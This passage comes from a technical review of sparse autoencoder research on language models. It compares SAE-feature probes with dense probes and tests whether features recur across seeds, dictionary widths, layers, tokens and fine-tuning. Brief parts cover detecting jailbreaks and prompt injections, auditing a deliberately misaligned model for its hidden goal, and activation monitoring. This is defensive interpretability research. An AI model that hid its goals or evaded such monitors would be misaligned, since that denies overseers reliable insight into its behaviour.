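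The shifted texts included translations, altered names and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether spurious features explained the poor results on these texts. On three tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank the top eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight features. These gains are small compared with the losses from the shift. The relevant features themselves did not generalize to the shifted texts. For example, the "living room" feature did poorly in French.

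Probe accuracy hardly depended on the dictionary's width, but it rose with the number of features active per token and the number of features in the probe. Both increases also make a probe harder to interpret, so the most accurate feature probes are the least interpretable.

Better SAE designs had not closed the gap by early 2025. SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), includes a sparse-probing test that scores a dictionary by how well a few of its features classify text. This score compares dictionaries only with one another, so even the top-ranked dictionary can lose to a dense probe. SAEBench also found more broadly that gains on the usual training metrics did not reliably lead to gains on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from the same project to compare eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly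 better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

### Giving both probes the whole text

All of these probes used only the last token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for feature probes that took each feature's maximum over the text. Their dense probe likewise took the maximum of each raw coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way works poorly, so the comparison may have favored the feature probes.

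They built a stronger dense baseline, an attention-pooled probe. It learns two vectors, *q* and *v*. The score of a text is

Σₜ αₜ (xₜ · v), with αₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

where xₜ is the activation on token *t*. The vector *v* scores each token for the concept, and *q* determines how much that token counts. If xₜ · q is 6 on the one insult in a 200-token comment and 0 elsewhere, the insult gets 67% of the total weight. In a plain average, it would get 0.5%.

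On a random sample of the datasets, last-token feature probes beat last-token baselines on the raw activations 2.2% of the time. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could also use each feature's maximum over the whole text. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use attention pooling as well, with either pooled or last-token versions available for both methods. More than half of the apparent wins had come from allowing pooling over the whole text only for the feature probes.

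This bears directly on the most positive study, in which Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features from three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic language in several languages. They report macro F1 scores above 0.8. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that are flagged, and macro F1 is its average over the classes. Their classifiers summed each feature over all tokens, while their baseline on the raw activations used only those at the last token. A second baseline used word counts from the whole text but did not use the language model.

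| | Last token only | Whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Gallifant (baseline), Kantamneni | Kantamneni |
| SAE features | Kantamneni | Gallifant, Kantamneni |

The top left and bottom right cells differ in two ways, so an advantage could come from the features or from the additional tokens. Gallifant and colleagues have no result in the top right cell that would distinguish these explanations.

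Pooling probably explains a good part of the disagreement, given how far the win rate fell in the other study, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies examined pooling, and that settling the matter would require the same model, data, feature selection and classifier on both sides. Gallifant and colleagues instead suspect the task and the selection of features. They used the entire dictionary, reduced to on-off values, while Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128 features. The on-off values are unlikely to be the reason, since Kantamneni and colleagues tried them and saw no significant benefit. The obvious next experiment would be to train an attention-pooled dense probe on the multilingual toxicity data.

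Even at face value, the positive result offers little support for choosing a few features. When Gallifant and colleagues varied the amount of toxicity data for training, a classifier on the full dictionary reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, and the last-token dense probe, a weak baseline, reached 0.80 to 0.85. A classifier on only the features with the largest class gaps, which is much closer to the method of Feldman and colleagues, scored 0.75 to 0.80. In a separate comparison across pairs of training and test languages, the small selection had a higher mean score than the full dictionary, so their ranking varies. But a classifier with weights on up to 131,000 features doesn't identify three features for a researcher to edit.

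In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a further negative result. They tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. They had expected an interpretable classifier to be more robust, but linear probes on the raw activations did better and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both this work and the 113-dataset study, so the two are not fully independent, but their agreement on a task of practical importance is still some evidence against SAE probes.

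### Known targets and unknown ones

In all of these tests, someone had already named the target and labelled examples of it. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong use for an SAE. A dense probe trained on civility labels can learn the best direction for civility directly, but it can't list the things that civil speakers do differently, because it mixes them all into that one direction. An SAE's dictionary offers thousands of separate candidate features that nobody had to think of beforehand.

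The main evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), by an overlapping group. Movva, Peng and colleagues trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected features that predict an outcome, and had a language model describe each one. For example, a feature that predicts clicks on headlines might be described as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a hypothesis to test on other texts. On synthetic data with known answers, the method recovered the true hypotheses better than its competitors, by at least 0.06 in F1. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods that rely on language models alone. The competitors were other ways of generating hypotheses, which is the right comparison for this purpose. These results do not contradict the negative probing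 results, because the method does not require the features to be the most accurate classifier.

Feldman and colleagues fall in between, because they know they want to study civility but not which aspect of it. Their search through labelled comments is therefore partly discovery, and discovery is a better reason for them to use SAE features than accuracy would be.

Dense probes can also help with discovery, though, so a finding made with an SAE may not have needed one. Kantamneni and colleagues found the telltale full stops in the ChatGPT dataset through a feature, but when they ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most to punctuation. Similarly, SAEs helped researchers extract the hidden goal of a deliberately altered model in an auditing game, but plain semantic search was a good baseline.

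The results on a grammar dataset are more favourable to feature probes. One feature appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that the dataset labelled as correct. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and by their majority vote a quarter of the dataset's labels were wrong. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences, but a probe on 128 features agreed with the corrected labels on these sentences considerably more often, and the single feature did so more often still. A probe with many weights probably learns to reproduce the annotators' mistakes, which a single feature has little capacity to do. The single feature was more useful for finding wrong labels, but all three methods had about the same overall accuracy, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

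### Where laboratories place SAEs in late 2026

The DeepMind team similarly regards SAEs as powerful for unsupervised discovery, but prefers to build a labelled dataset when it knows what it wants to study.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a move at Anthropic away from the long-term aim that SAEs were meant to serve, decomposing models completely into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is monitoring internal activations, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If the monitor has a known target with labelled examples, this is a detection task, where dense probes have the better record. The update followed work on other methods of discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente,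 Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents using this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the work was motivated by the need for experts to interpret SAE outputs, although SAEs have taught researchers a great deal. SAE research continues at Anthropic, and the June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, from the company's fellows programme.

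Some researchers question, more fundamentally, whether a separate dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. In support, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. If they are right, neurons could replace SAE features as the list of candidates, but researchers would still need a dense baseline. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword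 and similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

### Which comparison to run

Before trusting a feature probe, a researcher should train a dense probe on the same comments, give it the same tokens, and tune it with the same care. If the feature probe pools over the whole comment, the dense probe should use attention pooling or an equally good method. The researcher should choose between methods on validation data and make the final comparison on comments not used for training or validation, preferably from other cities.

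For a system that only has to flag uncivil comments, the dense probe is the sensible default, and a feature probe should replace it only if it performs better. Some loss of accuracy is acceptable when someone will use the individual features, for instance to choose which aspect of civility to vary in an experiment, to look for faults in the dataset, or to edit the model. Suppose a dense probe reaches an AUROC of 0.92 and a probe on 16 features reaches 0.88. The 16 features then capture most of what separates the two classes, and a list of features that includes insults, thanks and sarcasm is more useful to the experimenter than the additional 0.04.

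If the 16 features reach only 0.65, the list omits most of what distinguishes civil comments, and its top entry may be a minor aspect with a convincing name. The researcher can look for the reason in the larger fits, which the ranking procedure already produces. If accuracy climbs to 0.90 with 256 features, the concept is probably spread over many units, and editing any one of them may do little. If it stays near 0.65, the missing information may be in the reconstruction error, in features that the filters removed, or in combinations that a linear probe cannot use. The researcher then needs a different dictionary or a direction learned from the raw activations.

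## Checking whether a feature recurs in other dictionaries, layers and tokens

A feature's median rank comes from probes that all use the same dictionary. If the "Insults" feature ranks near the top in every fit, that unit of this SAE reliably helps classify the council comments. Another SAE trained on the same layer might contain the same feature, split it into several narrower ones, or contain nothing like it, and the median rank would be the same in each case.

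A feature doesn't have to recur to be useful for steering, because the edit has the same effect whether or not other SAEs learn the feature. But a claim about the model itself, such as that it represents insults as a single unit, needs more evidence, because a feature that disappears when someone retrains the SAE may be a product of one training run.

### Matching features by direction

The features of an SAE come in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore look for counterparts by comparing decoder directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

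cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) = (dᵢ · d′ⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′ⱼ‖)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some researchers take each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features can share a partner. Others use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features one to one and makes the sum of the cosines as large as possible. The choice makes little difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two methods produced almost identical sets of matched features.

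Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions would practically never be this similar. In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, even the closest of 16,000 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine similarity below 0.1. But 0.7 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so steering with the matched feature would push the activations about as far in other directions as in the intended one.

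Studies apply the threshold differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, require a cosine of 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions, and a feature must have the same partner in both comparisons. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside a lenient one that requires only a nearest neighbour with a similarity above 0.7. It also uses the absolute value of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a match, although steering with them would have opposite effects.

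A more basic problem is that two features can point in the same direction but be active on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether ablating a feature changes a model's output in the same way as ablating its match. The models were vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature. Depending on the model, layer and width, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none passed.

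Li also gives a formula for how far the two features' contributions differ at the layer where the ablation takes place:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here *c* is the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens, and *r* is the overall size of the match's activations relative to the first feature's. Checking whether the error was at most 0.25, the same limit as for the output, correctly predicted the outcome of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs on the first set of test images. Even with the best possible *r*, the error can't fall below 1 − (cρ)², so a pair needs cρ of at least 0.87 to stay within the limit. A pair whose *c* only just reaches the usual threshold of 0.7 therefore fails even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. The formula holds for any SAE with decoder directions of length 1, but it is unknown whether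 similar shares of pairs would pass in language models. For an insults feature, the researcher would run both SAEs on the same comments and compare the activations as well as the directions.

### Retraining with another random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They compared two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, and found that 42% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. The share was 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

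A feature with a convincing description can still have no counterpart in a second SAE. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at identifying where it was active. The feature assigned as its match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many that appeared in only one also had good descriptions.

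The overlap fell as the dictionary grew wider and as more features were active per token, and it rose with longer training. It was higher between SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features recurred, partly because their SAEs were smaller and used ReLU.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates a reappearance probability for each feature instead of one share for the whole dictionary. Its main experiment uses 96 TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features each, trained on one layer of GPT-2. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. Few features were near the average of about 0.75. Most recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

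Removing stable features, which recur in at least 95% of runs, damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features, which recur in at most 5%. The factor of four roughly compensated for the lower activity of the unstable features, which were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

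These results suggest that the ranking procedure may favour features that do not recur, because converting activations to z-scores raises the rank of rare features, and unstable features are rarer on average. If a highly ranked feature responds to a word fragment, the researcher has good reason to look for it in a second dictionary before basing an experiment on it.

A feature without a counterpart is not necessarily noise, though. The directions of the unstable features lie mostly in a part of the activation space that is similar across training runs, although the individual directions differ. In the toy dictionary, for example, the directions for insults, thanks and noise complaints are 120 degrees apart. If a second SAE learned three directions rotated by 60 degrees, each original feature's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of 0.5, so no feature would match at 0.7. Both dictionaries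 would still cover the same plane. They would divide the same information differently, and there would be no reason to treat either set of directions as the model's own.

Most features recur either nearly always or almost never, so a few retrained SAEs are enough to tell which group most of them belong to. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs has a 90% chance of matching in both of two new SAEs, while one that reappears in 5% has a 0.25% chance. After retraining, it is also worth ranking the new dictionary's features on the same comments. If insults, thanks and sarcasm rank highest again, the finding about civility is robust even if some of the directions have changed.

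### Wider and narrower dictionaries

A wider dictionary can contain features that a smaller one missed, as well as finer versions of those it had. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated these by moving features from one SAE into another. When they added a feature from a 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 to a 768-feature one, the reconstruction usually improved if the feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, because the added feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the similarity was higher, the reconstruction usually got worse, because it now included the same information twice.

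By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features were new. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. Leask and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold by inspecting the data. They used 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so the same cosine could count as a match in one model and not in the other.

A wider dictionary can also merge features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Training favours this code because it is sparser. For the council data, a wide dictionary might replace separate features for insults and officials with a single feature for insulting an official.

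To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four more basic ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. A feature for Einstein, for example, decomposed into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others, including one for words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five in 73% of cases. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it does not establish that the features consist entirely of these parts. But it shows that many features in a wide dictionary can be broken into smaller meaningful units. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

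### Splitting and absorption

Researchers use the term feature splitting when several specific features replace a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give a simple example from Gemma 2 2B. One SAE has no single feature for words that start with the letter L, but it has one for the capital letter and another for the lowercase letter. A sparse probe can detect this split because adding the second feature raises the probe's accuracy considerably.

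Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains in the dictionary and appears to work. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell the word and a dense probe can detect its first letter from the activations. A feature for variants of "short" is active instead. This feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's, but its activation is about five times as large. It therefore contributes roughly as much "starts with S" to the model's activations as the general feature does when active.

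Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model uses this contribution. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating what was left had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **s** the one for "short", perpendicular and each of length 1, and suppose the activation for the word is **p** + **s**. Two features, each active at strength 1, incur a penalty of 2. A single feature that points along **p** + **s** reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one feature is active only if another is, and reproduced absorption in a small artificial dataset. The SAE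 recovered each feature perfectly when the features occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the general feature stopped responding wherever the specific one was present.

In the council data, a general insults feature might not activate on the word "idiot" because the dictionary has a separate feature for it. In the earlier example, the insults feature was active in 20% of uncivil comments and no civil ones, which gave a gap Δ between the classes of 0.67. If "idiot" is the only insult in a quarter of the comments where the feature was active, the feature is active in 15% of uncivil comments instead, and the gap falls to 0.57. Ablating the general feature would also leave the separate "idiot" feature in place.

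Comparing decoder directions can't reveal this. In the artificial dataset, the general feature's direction was still exactly right, but the feature failed to activate in some cases where it should have. An insults feature with such a gap and one without it could therefore have a cosine similarity of 1. To find the missing cases, a researcher needs to run a dense probe for insults and list the comments it flags when the feature is inactive. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

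### The case for stable units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that these findings are compatible with a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms, even though the findings suggest that SAE features are largely artefacts of width, sparsity and chance. They assume that a model's representation of any input is an exact sum of at most *K* atoms from a much larger set. They prove that this set is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough and a mathematical condition keeps different combinations of atoms distinguishable. Any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many features on some of them.

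Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom. The central result, the recovery principle, concerns what such an SAE learns. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom *i* is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. An SAE with *m* features is guaranteed to recover atom *i* if

pᵢ ≥ C · (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … )

where C is a constant that does not depend on *m*. The sum in brackets is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the *m* most common. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks, so wider SAEs keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

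The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank and C were 1, an SAE with 4,096 features would be guaranteed to recover only about 64 atoms, although Peng and colleagues found that far more were recoverable in simulations. The proof also needs conditions that may not hold for a given SAE. Training must come close to the best possible reconstruction, and the number of active features must match *K*, which nobody knows for a real model. The proof also assumes that no atom depends on another atom being active. A separate theorem relaxes this last condition for simple hierarchies of one general atom and two specific ones.

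Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features of small SAEs recur in all larger ones | About 70% of the directions in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in each of the five larger SAEs |
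| SAEs trained on different texts share features | 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
| Large SAEs contain both general and specific features | Recovery at every level of three hierarchies was best at about 65,000 or 131,000 features |

All matches use the threshold of 0.7. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, 60% of the features in the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE and 66% in the Nemotron one recurred in every larger SAE. Some of the five text collections overlap, which probably explains part of why the shares in the second row are higher.

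The third prediction implies that a general feature lost to splitting should return in a wide enough dictionary. In the Gemini SAE with 512 features, the best feature for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". At 2,048 features, this fell to 24%, because a separate feature was active on those words instead. At 131,072 features, it was back at 95%. Peng and colleagues attribute the dip to a shortage of features. A small dictionary has one feature for the whole family, a medium one has a feature for each specific case with the general direction mixed in, and a large one has room for both. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs to use as many active features per text as the largest ones, so excessive sparsity may be the main cause.

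The finding that only 30% of features recur across seeds is compatible with a theory of stable features, because the two percentages measure different things. Peng and colleagues measure how many features of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, and the theory guarantees this only for common atoms. Paulo and Belrose compare two dictionaries of the same size, including all their rare features. Thirty percent of 131,000 is about 39,000 features, far more than a 4,096-feature SAE contains. The share of features that recur can therefore fall as dictionaries get wider, even as the number that recur grows.

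The disagreement with Leask and colleagues is harder to settle. Their GPT-2 SAEs had about 35 to 44 active features per token at every width, from 768 to 98,304 features. Under the theory, this low number would explain much of the splitting and merging, while Leask and colleagues expect that training larger SAEs won't be enough to produce a single correct set of features. Training wide SAEs with many more active features on a language model's residual stream would test this, and Peng and colleagues name it as a natural next step. Until then, Peng and colleagues' results apply most directly to work that uses text embeddings, such as Movva and colleagues' method for generating hypotheses. The theory does offer a useful test for a civility feature from the residual stream, since a real unit should have a counterpart in each wider dictionary for the same layer.

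### From one layer to the next

Decoder directions from different layers can be compared because every layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream. Cho and colleagues looked for counterparts of features in the next layer, both for features that respond to a single word and for those that respond to many. They measured each feature's similarity to the next layer with a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average similarity of random pairs of vectors. For features in layer 0, the first layer of GPT-2, the average Z-score was 10.7 for single-word features and 4.0 for the others.

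A match can have a high Z-score and still be poor, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so even a modest cosine similarity is unlikely to arise by chance. Even at a cosine threshold of 0.3, 87% of the features in layer 0 had no match in layer 1. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main dimensions of each dictionary and found an alignment of 0.26, where 1 means that both sets span the same space. Between later layers, the alignment was more than 0.9. Layer 0 probably differs because it mostly represents which word is present, before the model has combined it with much context.

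Features that match very strongly usually have similar meanings. The descriptions of pairs with a Z-score above 50 had an average similarity of 0.68, against 0.16 for pairs below 5. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. However, the strong pairs were overwhelmingly features for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". A feature for the word "shame" may therefore recur from layer to layer, but these results are little help in predicting whether a feature for sarcasm would.

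The Gemma results may overstate how much neighbouring layers have in common. Cho and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection published by Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. SAEs for neighbouring layers may therefore agree partly because they began with the same weights. Comparing SAEs with different seeds would remove this doubt.

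Feldman and colleagues use an early, a middle and a late layer, which are much further apart than the pairs of layers that Cho and colleagues compared. After the first few layers of GPT-2, 60% to 70% of features had a match in the next layer. If each feature had an independent 65% chance of a match at each step, only 12% would still be matched after five steps. The true share is probably higher because the same features tend to keep matching, but a feature with a match in the next layer may still have none in a distant one. If "insults" ranks highly in both the middle and the late layer, the researcher should treat these as two features and test the edit separately in each.

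### Across tokens

A feature can also outlast the token that activates it, or at least its direction can. Luo and colleagues measure this by projecting the activation on each token onto the feature's decoder direction. With pⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the projection of token *t* on the direction of feature *j*, they define

Rⱼ(τ) = (E[pⱼ⁽ᵗ⁺ᵗᵃᵘ⁾ | j active at t] − E[pⱼ]) / (E[pⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ | j active at t] − E[pⱼ])

where tau in the exponent is the same delay, τ tokens. Suppose the projection for an insults feature averages 0.5 over all tokens, 4.5 where the feature is active, and 1.5 ten tokens later. Then R(10) = (1.5 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.25, so a quarter of the increase remains.

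Some of this could arise simply because neighbouring words belong to the same sentence. As a control, Luo and colleagues joined whole sentences from different documents. The signal faded faster in this shuffled text than in real documents, for ordinary SAEs on both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Earlier activations also helped to reconstruct later tokens in real documents, but not in shuffled ones. So the directions carry some information about the document as a whole, although an ordinary SAE processes each token separately.

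Their Persistent SAE builds this in. Each feature has a state *h* that combines its previous state with the current activation *a*:

hⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ = λⱼ hⱼ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states, and each feature has its own λⱼ, learned during training. If a feature is not active again, its state loses half its value in about 7 tokens with λ = 0.9 and about 69 tokens with λ = 0.99. The factor 1 − λ keeps the state from growing without limit, but it also makes a slow feature respond weakly to a single activation. At λ = 0.99, an activation of 6 on one token raises the state by only 0.06, so a slow feature mainly reflects activations that recur over many tokens.

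Most features were fast. These tended to respond to letters, word fragments and nouns, and their descriptions were more accurate than those of the slowest 1%. The slow features were more often active on punctuation and conjunctions, and their states tracked the subject of the text. In texts spliced together from exam questions on different subjects, a probe on the slowest features identified the current subject almost as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels.

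Luo and colleagues also tested prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They trained probes at the end of the suspicious text to recognise an injection, then applied them up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs were most accurate at first but fell towards chance at later tokens, while slow features kept a clearer signal. For council comments, this suggests that slow features would suit a persistent tone, such as irritation, and fast ones individual insults.

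In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) designate 20% of the features as high-level before training. For these features, an additional loss term favours similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different activations on tokens from other texts. The comparison with other texts prevents the trivial solution in which every high-level feature is constant. The remaining features have to account for whatever the high-level ones leave unexplained. In their experiments, the high-level features grouped tokens by the topic and the question they came from, and the low-level ones grouped them more by part of speech.

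The preset division may be too crude, however. When Luo and colleagues measured Rⱼ(τ) for a Temporal SAE, its two groups did not clearly differ in how long their signals lasted. In the Persistent SAE, features with a higher λ did have longer-lasting signals. This comparison is more informative than their finding that the states of slow features change more smoothly. That finding follows largely from the formula, because *h* is a running average, whereas Rⱼ(τ) uses the model's own activations. A researcher can also calculate Rⱼ(τ) for a feature in any existing SAE, such as an insults feature, without training a new one.

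### Fine-tuned and other models

Companies and researchers regularly fine-tune language models, training them further on new data, so a feature found in one version may have to work in the next. There is little direct evidence that individual features survive fine-tuning. The two obvious tests are to run the old SAE on the new model, or to train a new SAE and match its features to the old ones. In the second test, a feature may lack a counterpart because the model changed or because the new SAE divided the activations differently.

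He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, avoid matching for this reason by training a single dictionary on 32 versions of a model saved during its original training. Each feature keeps the same number throughout but has a separate decoder direction for every version. Changes in the direction's length show when a feature emerges or fades, and changes in its angle show whether the feature has turned. In three Pythia models, the features reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. But He and colleagues studied the weights that turn the final activations into word scores, not the activations themselves, and they did not examine fine-tuning. A dictionary trained jointly on a model's activations before and after fine-tuning would answer the question more directly.

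Cho and colleagues' results allow an indirect comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, a version of the Llama model fine-tuned for reasoning. The SAEs for both models came from the same family, and both contained almost no single-word features by the usual activation-based test. The two dictionaries were broadly similar in this way, but this doesn't show whether any particular feature was in both.

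Feature directions can't be compared between unrelated models because each model has its own coordinates, so researchers must compare either the features' descriptions or their activations on the same texts. Peng and colleagues compared their 131,072-feature SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron and found about 11,000 pairs of features with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, roughly 8% of each dictionary. Cho and colleagues found that 24% of the single-word features in GPT-2 had a similarly described counterpart in Gemma.

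A researcher who wants to reuse the "Insults" feature after fine-tuning should first run the old SAE on the new model with the same council comments. If the reconstruction error has risen sharply, the dictionary no longer fits the model. If the error is similar and the feature is active on the same comments, the feature still detects the same thing. The researcher needs to repeat the steering experiment in either case, because fine-tuning for politeness could change how later layers respond to the feature without changing what it detects.

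### Choosing a check

Few projects need all of these checks, and some take much more work than others. Measuring Rⱼ(τ) or looking up a wider published dictionary requires no training, but testing a new seed means training another SAE.

| Intended use | Check | Result that should change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Steer this model with this SAE | None of the recurrence checks is necessary; test the edit itself | The edit fails or has unwanted effects |
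| Claim that the model represents insults as one unit | New seeds and wider dictionaries, comparing activations as well as directions | The counterpart is missing or active on different comments |
| List the aspects of civility | Repeat the ranking in several dictionaries and compare groups of related features | Whole themes appear in only one dictionary |
| Detect every insult | Use a dense probe to find comments on which the feature is silent | A specific feature has absorbed common insults |
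| Move an edit to another layer | Match activations and directions, then repeat the edit | The feature has no close match or the effect changes |
| Follow tone through a long discussion | Measure Rⱼ(τ) in natural and shuffled text | The signal fades within a sentence |
| Keep using a feature after fine-tuning | Run the old SAE on the new model and repeat the edit | Reconstruction, activity or the effect has changed |

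## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

A feature can rank first in every probe and recur in every dictionary even if nobody knows what activates it. Feldman and colleagues took the label "Insults" for one of their features from Neuronpedia, where language models write most of the descriptions after reading a few text excerpts per feature. If the description is wrong, experiments with that feature test something other than insults.

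### How language models write and score labels

To label a feature, a researcher runs the SAE over a large collection of text and saves the excerpts where the feature is most active. A language model reads these excerpts, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label describing what they have in common. A second model then gets only the label and some new excerpts, and predicts where the feature is active. The label scores well if these predictions are right.

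*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the scoring step. Suppose the feature is active on the word "disgrace" in "You people are a disgrace to this city".

- In simulation, the scoring model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
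- In detection, it decides whether the excerpt activates the feature at all.
- In fuzzing, it sees the excerpt with "disgrace" marked, or with a wrong word such as "city" marked, and decides whether the marking is correct.

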